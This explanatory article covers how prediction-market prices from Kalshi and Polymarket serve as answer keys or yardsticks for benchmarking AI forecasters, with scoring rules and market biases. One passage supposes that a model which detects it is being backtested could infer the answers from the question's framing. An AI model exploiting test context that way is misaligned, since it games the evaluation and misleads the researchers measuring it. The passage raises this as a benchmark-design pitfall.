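# Using market prices as ground truth when benchmarking AI forecasters

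## How a market price is used to judge a forecaster

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election result or a central bank's next interest rate decision. A contract on a likely event costs more than one on an unlikely event, so the prices serve as forecasts. In recent years researchers have used these prices to test how well AI systems predict the future. They typically ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the probability of an event and compare its answer with the market price. What they learn about the model depends on how accurate the price was, and economists have measured errors in market prices for decades.

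### Contracts, prices and calibration

The standard binary contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, these contracts trade at prices from 1 to 99 cents. Polymarket, another large exchange, runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Someone who buys at 70 cents gains 30 cents if the event happens and loses 70 cents if it doesn't, so she breaks even on average if the event has a 70% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. People commonly read the price where the two sides balance as a probability, so they take 70 cents to mean a 70% chance.

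That reading only works if the market is well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a study of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives the example of election night in November 2024, when presidential contracts traded near 62 cents. In a well-calibrated market, about 62% of contracts at that price should pay out. One election can't test this. The test needs many contracts, and the result depends on which ones are included. Le estimates that political contracts priced at 70 cents a week before the exchange settles them as yes or no have about an 83% chance of paying out.

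Good calibration is also possible without forecasting skill. Of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data, 38.1% ended in yes. A forecaster who answered 38% to every one of those questions would have near-perfect calibration, but the forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't show which contracts were more likely to end in yes.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers grade a single forecast by coding the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasting 0.50 on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25.

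Counting only right and wrong calls would ignore how confident the forecaster was. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The Brier score distinguishes them, giving 0.2025 and 0.0025 respectively if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it doesn't.

The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.95 scores 0.05 if the event happens and 3.00 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens.

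The Brier and log scores are both "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. They can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the true chance is 0.70 and two forecasters answer 0.79 and 0.60. The forecast of 0.79 gets the better expected Brier score because it is closer to the truth, but 0.60 gets the better expected log score, though barely (0.6325 to 0.6332, where lower is better), because 0.79 leaves so little probability for the event not happening. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong forecast depends only on its distance from the true chance. This makes the algebra easy, and tests of AI forecasters mostly use the Brier score.

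Write q for the true probability of an event and f for the forecast. Nobody observes q for a single event; one can think of it as the share of cases, among many that look alike beforehand, in which the event happens. The forecast then has an expected Brier score of

q(1−f)² + (1−q)f² = q(1−q) + (f−q)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score on an event is q(1−q) + (f−q)², where q is the event's true probability and f is the forecast. The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second comes from the forecaster's own error. Even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.25 on a coin flip but only 0.09 on an event with a 10% chance, so a raw Brier score of 0.15 could be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. Researchers need something to compare the score with, and a market price gives them an existing forecast of the same event.

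### Answer key, yardstick, input

When a benchmark treats the market price as the correct answer, it scores a forecaster by how far its forecast is from the price, regardless of the outcome. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, scored a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater this way on 1,750 markets that were still open. Tests of AI traders use prices in a similar way to value bets that haven't been resolved. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) calculates profit using the current price in place of the outcome until the market resolves, but reports the results for resolved and unresolved bets separately.

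The benchmark computes Brier scores for the forecast and the market price against the actual outcome, then subtracts the forecast's score from the price's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) call this difference the Alpha Score in *Foresight Arena*. In their example, the price is 0.60, the AI system answers 0.80, and the event happens. The price scores 0.16 and the system 0.04, so the system's edge over the price is +0.12. A system that copies the price has an edge of zero.

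A price can also be an input, which the forecaster sees before it answers. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), some of the models tested had the market price in their prompt. Alur and colleagues note that the best overall LLM forecaster in that study scored 0.109 on the questions from prediction markets, worse than the 0.096 scored by the price alone, even though the model had been shown the price.

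### Why benchmark designers want prices

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) agree in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this is the ideal, but it can take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. So researchers often run backtests, in which they ask about events that have already happened and try to ensure the model has no information from after some past date.

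Backtests leak information about the future. When Paleka and Goel's team searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, the results still leaned heavily toward US politics, an association the date acquired only in 2021. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. If the model can detect that this is a backtest, it can infer that the answer is no, because the question must already have an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

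Karger and colleagues avoid the leaks by using only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast, but they must then wait for the outcomes. A market price removes the wait because it exists on the day of the forecast. Consistency checks also avoid the wait. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether a model's probabilities fit together logically, for instance whether it gives both major US parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. On questions from two forecasting sites, their overall measure of inconsistency had a correlation of 0.85 with the models' Brier scores. That is impressive for a test that doesn't use outcomes, but a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong, while a price at least carries information about the event.

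Scores are also noisy. A perfect forecast of 0.80 on an 80% event scores 0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 the fifth time, so it takes many questions for the average to settle. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many a yardstick benchmark needs. On a question with true probability q, forecast f and price m, the edge has a variance of 4q(1−q)(f−m)². For even-odds events and forecasts 15 points away from the price, detecting a true edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real edge. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Fifty contracts on the same election night are not independent, so a real benchmark may need more.

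Scoring against the price removes this noise, because the same forecast on the same question always gets the same score. It also gives researchers far more questions. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, only 64 markets had closed by the cut-off date, compared with 1,750 open ones.

### What a wrong price does to each score

Now let the price be m = q + b, where b is the market's error: negative if the price is too low, positive if it is too high. Against outcomes, b doesn't matter, and the expected Brier score is still q(1−q) + (f−q)². Against the price, the score is

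(f−m)² = (f−q)² − 2b(f−q) + b².

The middle term causes the trouble. If the forecaster errs in the same direction as the market, b and (f−q) have the same sign and the term lowers the score, which is a reward. If the forecaster errs in the opposite direction, the term is a penalty. With the price as a yardstick, the forecaster's expected edge is the price's expected Brier score minus its own:

[q(1−q) + b²] − [q(1−q) + (f−q)²] = b² − (f−q)².

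Take an event with a true probability of 0.80 and a price of 0.70, so that b = −0.10, and compare three forecasters.

| Forecast | Score against the price | Expected Brier score against the outcome | Expected edge over the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

When forecasts are scored against the price, the perfect forecaster ties with the worst of the three, and the one who copies the market scores best. Adding more questions of this kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking, because there is no noise to average away. The score also depends on the direction of the forecaster's error. Forecasts of 0.90 and 0.70 are equally far from the true probability, and both have an expected score of 0.17 against outcomes, but against the price 0.90 scores 0.04 and 0.70 scores 0.

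Comparing forecasters with the market price ranks them correctly. Every forecaster faces the same b², so 0.80 comes first, 0.70 second and 0.60 last. But the meaning of "beating the market" depends on the price. In the example, any forecast between 0.70 and 0.90 has a positive expected edge, whereas no forecast would have had one if the price had been 0.80. A positive edge can therefore reflect a bad price as much as a good forecaster. It is also hard to detect. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, it would take roughly 400 questions like this one to distinguish the perfect forecaster from one that copies the price.

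Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that a consistently positive edge over many rounds is strong evidence that a forecaster has better information than the market, but their own mathematics shows that the edge could also come from better calibration. They use a standard decomposition of the Brier score into the uncertainty of the questions, plus calibration error, minus "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The uncertainty is the same for the forecaster and the price, so it cancels, and the edge is the sum of the forecaster's advantages in resolution and calibration. If the market has almost no calibration error, as they assume for busy Polymarket contracts, a positive edge must come from better resolution. But if prices are all too close to 50%, a simple formula that moves each price a little further from 50% earns a positive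 edge without any news about the events.

Including the market price in the prompt makes forecasters harder to tell apart. Suppose two models would have answered 0.80 and 0.60 on their own, but each moves halfway to the price of 0.70. Their answers become 0.75 and 0.65, and the gap between their expected Brier scores shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02. If both models copy the price, the gap disappears.

Many market errors follow a pattern, so their effect on an answer-key benchmark doesn't average out over many questions the way the effect of random errors largely would. Traders tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones (the favorite–longshot bias), and in some US elections prices have been too high for one party's candidates.

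### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

The error b can arise without anyone making a mistake. Manski (2006) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the price need not equal the traders' average belief, even in a very simple market.

In Manski's model, traders have limited budgets, disagree about how likely the event is, and don't mind risk. Traders who put the event's probability above the price spend their whole budget on yes contracts, and those who put it below the price spend it all on no contracts. Each yes contract needs a matching no contract. At a price of 33 cents for yes and 67 cents for no, a dollar buys twice as many yes contracts as no contracts, so the numbers of contracts match only if twice as many traders bet on no as on yes. In general, the share of traders whose belief is above the price has to equal the price.

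The price only loosely constrains the traders' average belief. At a price of m, the average can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m², which for a 70-cent contract is 49% to 91%. The average is near 49% when 70% of traders put the chance just above 70% and the rest think the event impossible. In a less extreme case, close to the example with q = 0.80, beliefs are spread evenly from 57% to 100%. The average is then about 79%, but the price settles at 70 cents. That average may well be right, in which case the price is nine points too low even though every trader acted sensibly on his own belief.

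Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier draft of Manski's paper. Their objection is to the all-or-nothing betting. Most people dislike risk and would stake only part of their money, and more of it the further the price is from what they believe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz start with traders who have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Such a trader buys

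wealth × (belief − m) / [m(1−m)]

contracts, and sells if the number is negative. Demand rises in a straight line with belief, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price equals an average that weights each belief by wealth.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz computed the gap between price and average belief for traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the gap was typically within one point. It grew with wider disagreement and was largest for prices near $0 and $1. They call Manski's case a worst case, and some field evidence supports them. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted a range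 of belief distributions to those two figures, and every distribution had an average between 54% and 59%. They also had data from a football contest in which about 1,300 contestants per game stated their probabilities. Market prices stayed close to the contestants' average, and where they differed, they were more extreme, whereas Manski's model predicts prices closer to 50 cents than the average belief.

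*Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012) proved that the price exactly equals the average belief for every possible spread of beliefs only if utility is logarithmic. Even then, the equality fails when the event would also affect traders' wealth outside the market. People who would gain from the event can sell contracts on it as insurance, which lowers the price. By the paper's formula, if the average belief is 80% and the event would raise every trader's wealth by a tenth, the price falls to about 78 cents.

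News can also create a gap. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) shows that prices underreact to information when traders can invest only limited amounts. Good news raises the price, so optimists can afford fewer contracts, and the price rises less than the news alone would justify.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the better evidence on the usual size of the gap between the price and traders' average belief. An error of one percentage point makes b² equal to 0.0001, which is too small to detect in any benchmark. But a benchmark's accuracy also depends on whether that average belief is right, and a model of how beliefs turn into prices can't show that.

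### When a stand-in for the outcome still works

Scoring forecasts against something other than the outcome can work. Witkowski and colleagues showed that squared distance from a stand-in, which they call a proxy, rewards honest forecasts exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average is q for every true probability q.

A proxy can be unbiased even if it is wrong every time. Suppose that events with a true probability of 0.80 have prices of 0.70 half the time and 0.90 the other half. Against the price, a forecast of 0.80 always scores 0.01, a forecast of 0.70 averages 0.02 (0 half the time and 0.04 the other half), and a forecast of 0.60 averages 0.05. The order is right again, and the differences between the scores are the same as they would be against outcomes. In the algebra, the middle term −2b(f−q) averages to zero, and b² is the same for every forecast.

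The condition must hold for every true probability, not just on average. A market that prices 80% events at 70 cents and 20% events at 30 cents fails it, because the errors don't cancel at either probability. Over an equal number of each, though, the average error is zero, and a quick check would find nothing wrong. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20, then scores 0.01 on every question, while one who answers 0.70 and 0.30 gets a perfect 0.

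Witkowski and colleagues also assume that the forecaster doesn't know the proxy's actual value. If the forecaster can see the market price, even an unbiased price is a poor standard, because copying it earns a perfect score. Leaving the price out of the prompt may not be enough. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that a model can pick up market forecasts from its training data or a web search, which makes comparing the model with the market circular. Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the websites of the most popular prediction markets in their live tests, but a news article that quotes the odds could still get through.

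Witkowski and colleagues tested their method on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the average of the participants' own forecasts, pushed away from 50% by a formula, rather than a market price. With 30 questions, scoring against outcomes identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 82% of the time, and scoring against the proxy did so 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because so few yes-or-no outcomes are a noisy measure of skill. With more questions it fell behind, and its accuracy seemed to level off below that of outcome scoring, which the researchers take as a sign that the proxy had some bias.

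One of their motivating examples was whether humans will have traveled to Mars by 2030, a question that takes too long to resolve. But market prices tend to be less accurate for distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that the expected return on a contract is the same whether it pays out next week or in five years, while the return on putting the money elsewhere, such as the stock market, grows with time. Traders therefore have less reason to correct a wrong price when the payout is years away.

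## Kalshi: cheap contracts that win too rarely

Researchers first found the favorite–longshot bias at the racetrack. American tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which the track pools all the money bet on a race, keeps a cut and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. A horse that attracts 5% of the pool in effect has a price of 5 cents. *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) compared the odds with race results and found that bettors put too much money on horses with little chance and too little on favorites. *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (Ali, 1977) found the same pattern in about 20,000 harness races. *Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Thaler and Ziemba, 1988) reviewed the evidence, which showed that bets on the longest shots lost most of the money staked, while bets on extreme favorites could make a small profit even after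 the track's cut.

### Rival explanations

One explanation for overpriced longshots is that bettors enjoy risk and will accept a worse average return for the chance of a big win. Another is that they overestimate small probabilities. Ordinary bets on the winner can't distinguish the two, so Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, looked at bets on combinations, such as naming the first two horses in order. If people misjudge probabilities, they misjudge each part of the combination and the errors multiply, whereas the effect of a taste for risk depends only on the odds of the whole bet. The prices of combination bets fit misjudged probabilities better.

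Ali showed that the bias can also arise among bettors who neither enjoy risk nor misjudge probabilities on average, if they disagree about the horses' chances. A horse's price at the track is its share of the money bet, so disagreement can hold a favorite's price below its true chance, as in Manski's model. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) shows that this effect disappears in a prediction market without fees if the traders are as cautious as those in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model and their beliefs are right on average.

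Ottaviani and Sørensen traced the bias to private information. In their account, many bettors have their own tips and bet at the last minute without seeing each other's bets. Heavy betting on a horse shows that many people had good news about it, but by then the pool has closed and nobody can act on it, so favorites win more often than their final odds suggest. In Shin's model from the early 1990s, as Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) explain in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, the bias arises because a bookmaker shades the odds to guard against bettors with inside information. Neither account fits Kalshi well. Its traders can see the price move and respond, and, as Bartlett and O'Hara point out, none of them has a bookmaker's power to set the odds.

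Fees can cause similar losses even when prices are accurate. Suppose an exchange charges 1 cent per contract. A trader who buys a contract on a 5% event pays 6 cents for something worth 5 and loses 17% on average. A trader who takes the other side pays 96 cents for something worth 95 and loses 1% on average. In Whelan's model, such a flat fee even pushes the price of a longshot slightly below its true probability, because it deters more buyers of cheap contracts than of expensive ones. Losses on cheap contracts therefore don't prove that their prices are too high. To measure the error in a price, one has to compare the price before fees with how often the event happens.

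### How often Kalshi contracts win

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, made this comparison for Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used markets that stayed open for at least 24 hours and excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents between buying and selling prices. That left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract they recorded the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals going back ten days, which gave 156,986 yes prices. They also counted the matching no prices, which mirror the yes prices and double the total to 313,972. The study's "over 300,000 contracts" is therefore a count of prices from those 46,282 contracts.

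The win rate rises with the price, but low-priced contracts win less often than their price implies, and high-priced contracts win more often than theirs implies. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lose more than 60% of their money on average. The losses shrink as the price rises, and buyers make small profits on contracts above 50 cents. The average return across all contracts is −20% before fees.

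That average can be negative even though, before fees, one trader's loss is another's gain, because it averages percentage returns rather than dollars. If one trader buys yes for 5 cents, another buys no for 95 cents and the event doesn't happen, the first loses 100% and the second gains 5.3%. Their average return is −47%, although the first has lost only 5 cents to the second. Such pairs dominate the average because two-thirds of the prices in the study are at most 10 cents or at least 90.

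Fees explain little of the pattern. In an earlier version of the study, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) applied Kalshi's fee to both sides of every trade, and the average return fell only from −20% to −22%.

The researchers also tested for bias with a regression. For each yes contract, they subtracted the price from the outcome and fitted a straight line to the differences. With unbiased prices the line would be flat at zero. They found, in cents,

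average outcome − price = −1.736 + 0.034 × price.

By this formula, contracts priced at 5 cents win about 3.4% of the time, those at 50 cents win 50%, and those at 95 cents win about 96.5%. The formula fails at the lowest prices, where it gives 1-cent contracts a negative win rate, but it is a useful estimate of the bias over most of the range.

Prices become more accurate as closing nears. The average absolute difference between price and outcome falls each day, with a steep drop on the last day. But the bias persists. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that prices were unbiased at every horizon from ten days before closing to the final trade. New information can make most prices more accurate while traders still overpay for the outcomes that remain unlikely.

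Heavier trading doesn't remove the bias either, since it appears in all five groups when Bürgi and colleagues sort contracts by trading volume. They found a weaker bias in 2025, when the slope of the line was 0.021, than in 2024, when it was 0.048. Earlier research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange without fees, found no favorite–longshot bias, so the bias isn't inevitable in a prediction market.

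### Makers and takers

Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it, and the exchange records which is which. Takers had an average return of −31.46% and makers −9.64%. Takers also paid a fee, while makers paid none during the study period. Both groups lost heavily on cheap contracts, but takers bought more of them. They bought 56.5% of the contracts costing 10 cents or less, compared with 43.5% of those costing 90 cents or more. Makers who bought at 50 cents or above earned 2.6% on average.

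The negative average for makers again results from averaging percentages. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi up to March 2026 and measured profits in cents per contract instead. Before fees, makers earned 0.82 cents per contract in markets on topics such as inflation, interest rates and share indexes, and 1.91 cents in markets about a single company or person.

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain why both makers and takers lose on cheap contracts. In the model, traders disagree about how likely an event is, and each takes the action with the highest expected profit. In their example, a Kalshi market on US inflation in April 2025, a trader could buy yes as a taker for 32 cents, plus a fee of about 1.5 cents, or offer 28 cents for yes as a maker, but might then never find a counterparty. The model gives posted offers a 60% chance of a match.

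A trader who thinks the event has a 35% chance expects to gain 1.5 cents, after the fee, by accepting the 32-cent offer. She does better by posting her own offer to buy at 28 cents, which would gain her 7 cents if someone accepted it, or 4.2 cents on average. A trader who puts the chance at 50% does better by buying immediately, since he expects to gain 16.5 cents that way and 13.2 by posting. Buying immediately becomes the better choice once a trader puts the chance above about 42%. Takers therefore have more extreme beliefs than makers and tend to overpay by more, and the fee adds to their losses.

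Disagreement and fees explain why takers do worse than makers, but they don't explain why makers lose on cheap contracts. If beliefs are right on average, makers in the model profit at every price, and their percentage returns are highest on the cheapest contracts. The Kalshi data show the opposite. So Bürgi and colleagues shifted the average belief toward 50%:

average belief = true probability + β × (0.5 − true probability).

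With β = 0.09, their preferred value, traders on average put the probability of an event with a 5% chance at about 9%. The model with this value reproduces the returns of both groups well. In the best-fitting 5% of the versions they tried, β was between 0.06 and 0.12.

This supports the view that people misjudge small probabilities, but it doesn't settle the matter. All the traders in the model maximize expected profit, so the researchers never tested a version in which some buy longshots for the thrill and would therefore also overpay for cheap contracts. The evidence against the thrill-seeking explanation still comes mainly from Snowberg and Wolfers's work on combination bets.

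Buying favorites is profitable on average, and Bürgi and colleagues suggest several reasons why traders haven't bought enough of them to eliminate the profit. The markets are small, with a median of $8,982 staked per contract. The 2.6% return to makers on contracts at 50 cents and above has a standard deviation of 33%. Traders also may not have known about the pattern before the study.

### Overpaying for yes

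A 5-cent contract can be a bet that something unlikely will happen (yes) or that something likely won't (no). Becker (2025), in *Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, found that takers on Kalshi overpay for yes in particular, and that yes contracts do worse than no contracts at the same price. The favorite–longshot bias should affect both equally, so it doesn't explain the difference. Becker calls the loss from overpaying for yes an "optimism tax". For low-priced yes contracts, it adds to the usual longshot bias.

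Bartlett and O'Hara found that the optimism is concentrated in markets about a single company or person, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl or whether an executive would use a certain phrase on an earnings call. In these markets, yes contracts are overpriced at every price level. Those priced in the forties settle as yes 37% of the time, 8.6 points less often than their prices imply. In markets on economic data and asset prices, the average price of yes is within 0.2 points of the win rate.

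A study that pools yes and no contracts can miss this error. Suppose yes contracts win 37% of the time at 45 cents and 47% of the time at 55 cents. The no contracts opposite the 55-cent yes contracts cost 45 cents and win 53% of the time. Pooling yes and no contracts at 45 cents then gives a win rate of 45%, which matches the price and hides the error. Bürgi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only yes contracts in their regression, which showed almost no error at 50 cents. But single-name markets were a small part of Kalshi before 2025. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers in these markets began consistently ending up on the losing side only in late 2024, and did so increasingly often until early 2026. The classic bias may have weakened on Kalshi while this error grew.

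Selling yes in every such market would have been profitable on average, but risky. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that a maker who only sold yes would have earned about twice as much per market as one who traded on both sides, but those earnings would have varied more than three times as much. The worst losses would all have come in markets that settled as yes, where some buyers may have known the outcome.

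### From a loss per dollar to a probability error

A loss of 60% suggests a badly wrong price, but a benchmark that uses the Brier score measures the error in probability points. The conversion is simple. A contract pays $1 if it wins, so before fees

win rate = price × (1 + return).

A return of −60% on 5-cent contracts means a win rate of 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, so the price is 3 percentage points too high. A forecaster who answered 2% instead of 5% would improve the expected Brier score by 0.03², or 0.0009.

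Even that is probably too much, because −60% is an average for all contracts from 1 to 10 cents. The regression formula gives returns of about −83% for a 2-cent contract, −31% for a 5-cent contract and −14% for a 10-cent contract. The average can reach −60% if most of the contracts are near the bottom of that range, where a price can't be more than a cent or two too high. At 5 cents, the regression implies an error of 1.6 points, and correcting it improves the Brier score by only 0.0002.

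The table compares both estimates with the political contracts Le studied. Those contracts win about 83% of the time when they cost 70 cents one week before settlement. The gains are what a forecaster could expect from using the true win rate instead of the price.

| Price and win rate | Return to buyers before fees | Error in the price | Brier gain | Log score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, wins 3.4% | −31% | 1.6 points | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
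| 5 cents, wins 2% | −60% | 3 points | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 70 cents, wins 83% | +19% | 13 points | 0.0169 | 0.045 |

The cheap contracts have the largest returns in absolute value but the smallest Brier gains. The return divides the error by the price, so a small error on a cheap contract becomes a large percentage. The Brier score squares the error and doesn't divide by the price, so the same error has little effect on it.

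The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors at extreme prices. A 1.6-point error at 5 cents worsens the log score about six times as much as the same error at 50 cents, but it affects the Brier score equally at both prices. Forecasting 3.4% instead of 5% on these contracts improves the expected Brier score by 0.7% and the log score by 1.9%. If the win rate is 2%, forecasting 2% instead of 5% improves them by 4% and 11%.

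But a more sensitive score doesn't remove the noise. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, detecting the Brier gain from answering 3.4% instead of 5% would take about 3,300 independent questions. The same calculation for the log score gives about 3,800. Both tests depend on how many of these rare events happen, and even 3,300 questions would produce only about 113. Still, in a benchmark that mixes cheap contracts with others, the log score gives the cheap ones more weight.

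### Which benchmark results the bias can distort

The favorite–longshot bias on Kalshi is too small to explain a substantial Brier edge over the price. By the regression formula, correcting the bias improves the Brier score by less than 0.0003 at any price, so an AI system that beats Kalshi prices by 0.01 must also be gaining from something else. The gap of 0.013 between market prices and the best language model in ForecastBench is more than 40 times that maximum. The bias matters just as little when a benchmark scores forecasts against the price. A perfect forecaster who answers 3.4% on a 5-cent contract scores only 0.0002 worse than one who copies the price, which is far less than the usual differences between models.

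This holds for the average bias across Kalshi, but not for every set of questions. In single-name markets, lowering a price in the forties by 8.6 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.007. A benchmark built from questions about what celebrities and executives will do could therefore reward a model for forecasting lower probabilities than the market, even if it had no information about the people involved.

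Percentage improvements can also mislead when most of the questions are about unlikely events. Suppose 5-cent contracts win 2% of the time. A program that always answers 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0200, while the price scores 0.0205. The program would beat the market by more than 2% without reading the questions. Under the log score, it would get an infinitely bad score if even one of these events happened.

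This bias most affects benchmarks that measure betting profit. At the regression's win rate, a model that buys yes at 5 cents loses 31% of its stake on average, and a model that buys no at 95 cents gains 1.6% before fees. Two models could take opposite sides of this bet because one forecasts slightly above 5% and the other slightly below. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, but their average returns would differ by more than 30 percentage points.

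## Polymarket: a bias that changes with how contracts are counted

Buyers of cheap contracts on Kalshi lost money in both busy and quiet markets, whether they were makers or takers. On Polymarket, the same purchases of cheap contracts show a loss or a gain depending on how researchers average them. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports this result from 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026.

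### Contracts and the events they belong to

Polymarket groups related contracts under a heading it calls an event. The event "Presidential Election Winner 2024" contained separate contracts on Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, and less likely candidates. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe call the heading a "parent event" and each contract under it a "child market".

The 614,883 traded contracts belong to 255,427 events, an average of 2.4 contracts per event. Most events have only one contract, but the largest, a sports event, has 144.

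The researchers compared the price of every purchase in a resolved contract with its final payout, before fees and assuming the buyer held the contract until it resolved. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favorites, whether the buyer chose yes or no. Longshots made up 18% of purchases but 1.2% of the money spent, while favorites made up 10.5% of purchases and 43% of the money.

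### Three averages of the same purchases

The researchers averaged the returns in three ways: by pooling all the money, by giving each contract equal weight, and by giving each event equal weight. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| What counts equally | Return on longshots | Return on favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.35% (−46.99 to +8.30) | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |
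| Each contract | −6.30% (−8.38 to −4.22) | +0.277% (0.242 to 0.312) |
| Each event | +4.09% (+1.29 to +6.90) | +0.392% (0.345 to 0.440) |

Favorites earn a small profit under all three methods, but longshots go from a large loss to a gain.

To see how this can happen, suppose an election has ten outsiders, each priced at 5 cents with a true chance of 4%, so their buyers lose 20% on average. Four unrelated events have one contract each, also priced at 5 cents but with a true chance of 6%, so their buyers gain 20% on average. The average return is −8.6% across the 14 contracts, because ten of them belong to the election, but +12% across the five events, because the election then counts only once. If traders spend $900 on the election's outsiders and $100 on the other four contracts, the average return per dollar is −16%.

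Similarly, on Polymarket, weighting events equally instead of contracts raises the longshot return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowers it by 23.4 points, because traders spent the most on longshots in events where longshots did badly. How the researchers combined contracts within an event made almost no difference (0.06 points).

The real pattern is less tidy than the example. Events with a single contract, about 80% of the total, lost 2.3% on longshots. The gain in the event average comes largely from the 23,247 events with two to five contracts, where longshots gained 47%. Without that group, the average event would show a loss of about 0.4%. The worst results were in the 1,836 events with more than 25 contracts, where longshots lost 34% with each contract weighted equally. These events are less than 1% of the total but contain 15% of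 the contracts.

The longshot figures are also sensitive to other choices, and are less robust than the profit on favorites. The event average becomes a loss of 4.9% if longshots are defined as purchases below 20 cents instead of 10. The contract average becomes a gain of 30.7% when the sample includes only contracts scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data end. The loss per dollar remains a loss in both checks, and its confidence interval excludes zero when the researchers leave out purchases at 2 cents or less.

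### How far the prices are from the win rates

According to the financial news outlet Investment Officer, Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther reached a more favorable conclusion in *Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025), after studying more than 124 million Polymarket trades worth $48 billion. They concluded that "prices on Polymarket are good estimates of the probabilities of future events", although traders bought too much of "yes" and of the default option.

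A loss of 19% per dollar is compatible with that verdict. The average longshot in the pooled data cost 1.17 cents, so the loss amounts to an error of only 0.23 percentage points. With equal weight per contract, longshots won 0.24 points more often than their prices implied, yet their average return was negative. This can happen because the same error in points changes the return more when the contract is cheaper. For example, if one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of winning, and another costs 8 cents and has a 10% chance, the expected returns are −50% and +25%, an average of −12.5%. The chances differ from the prices by −0.5 and +2 points, an average of +0.75.

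The middle of the price range matters far more for a benchmark that uses the Brier score, and the size of the error there depends on the counting method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each contract equal weight and found that contracts bought at 60 to 65 cents won 7.3 percentage points more often than their prices implied, while those bought at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 points less often. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, counted each trade once and found errors below one point in all ten price bands, including 0.5 points at 60 to 70 cents.

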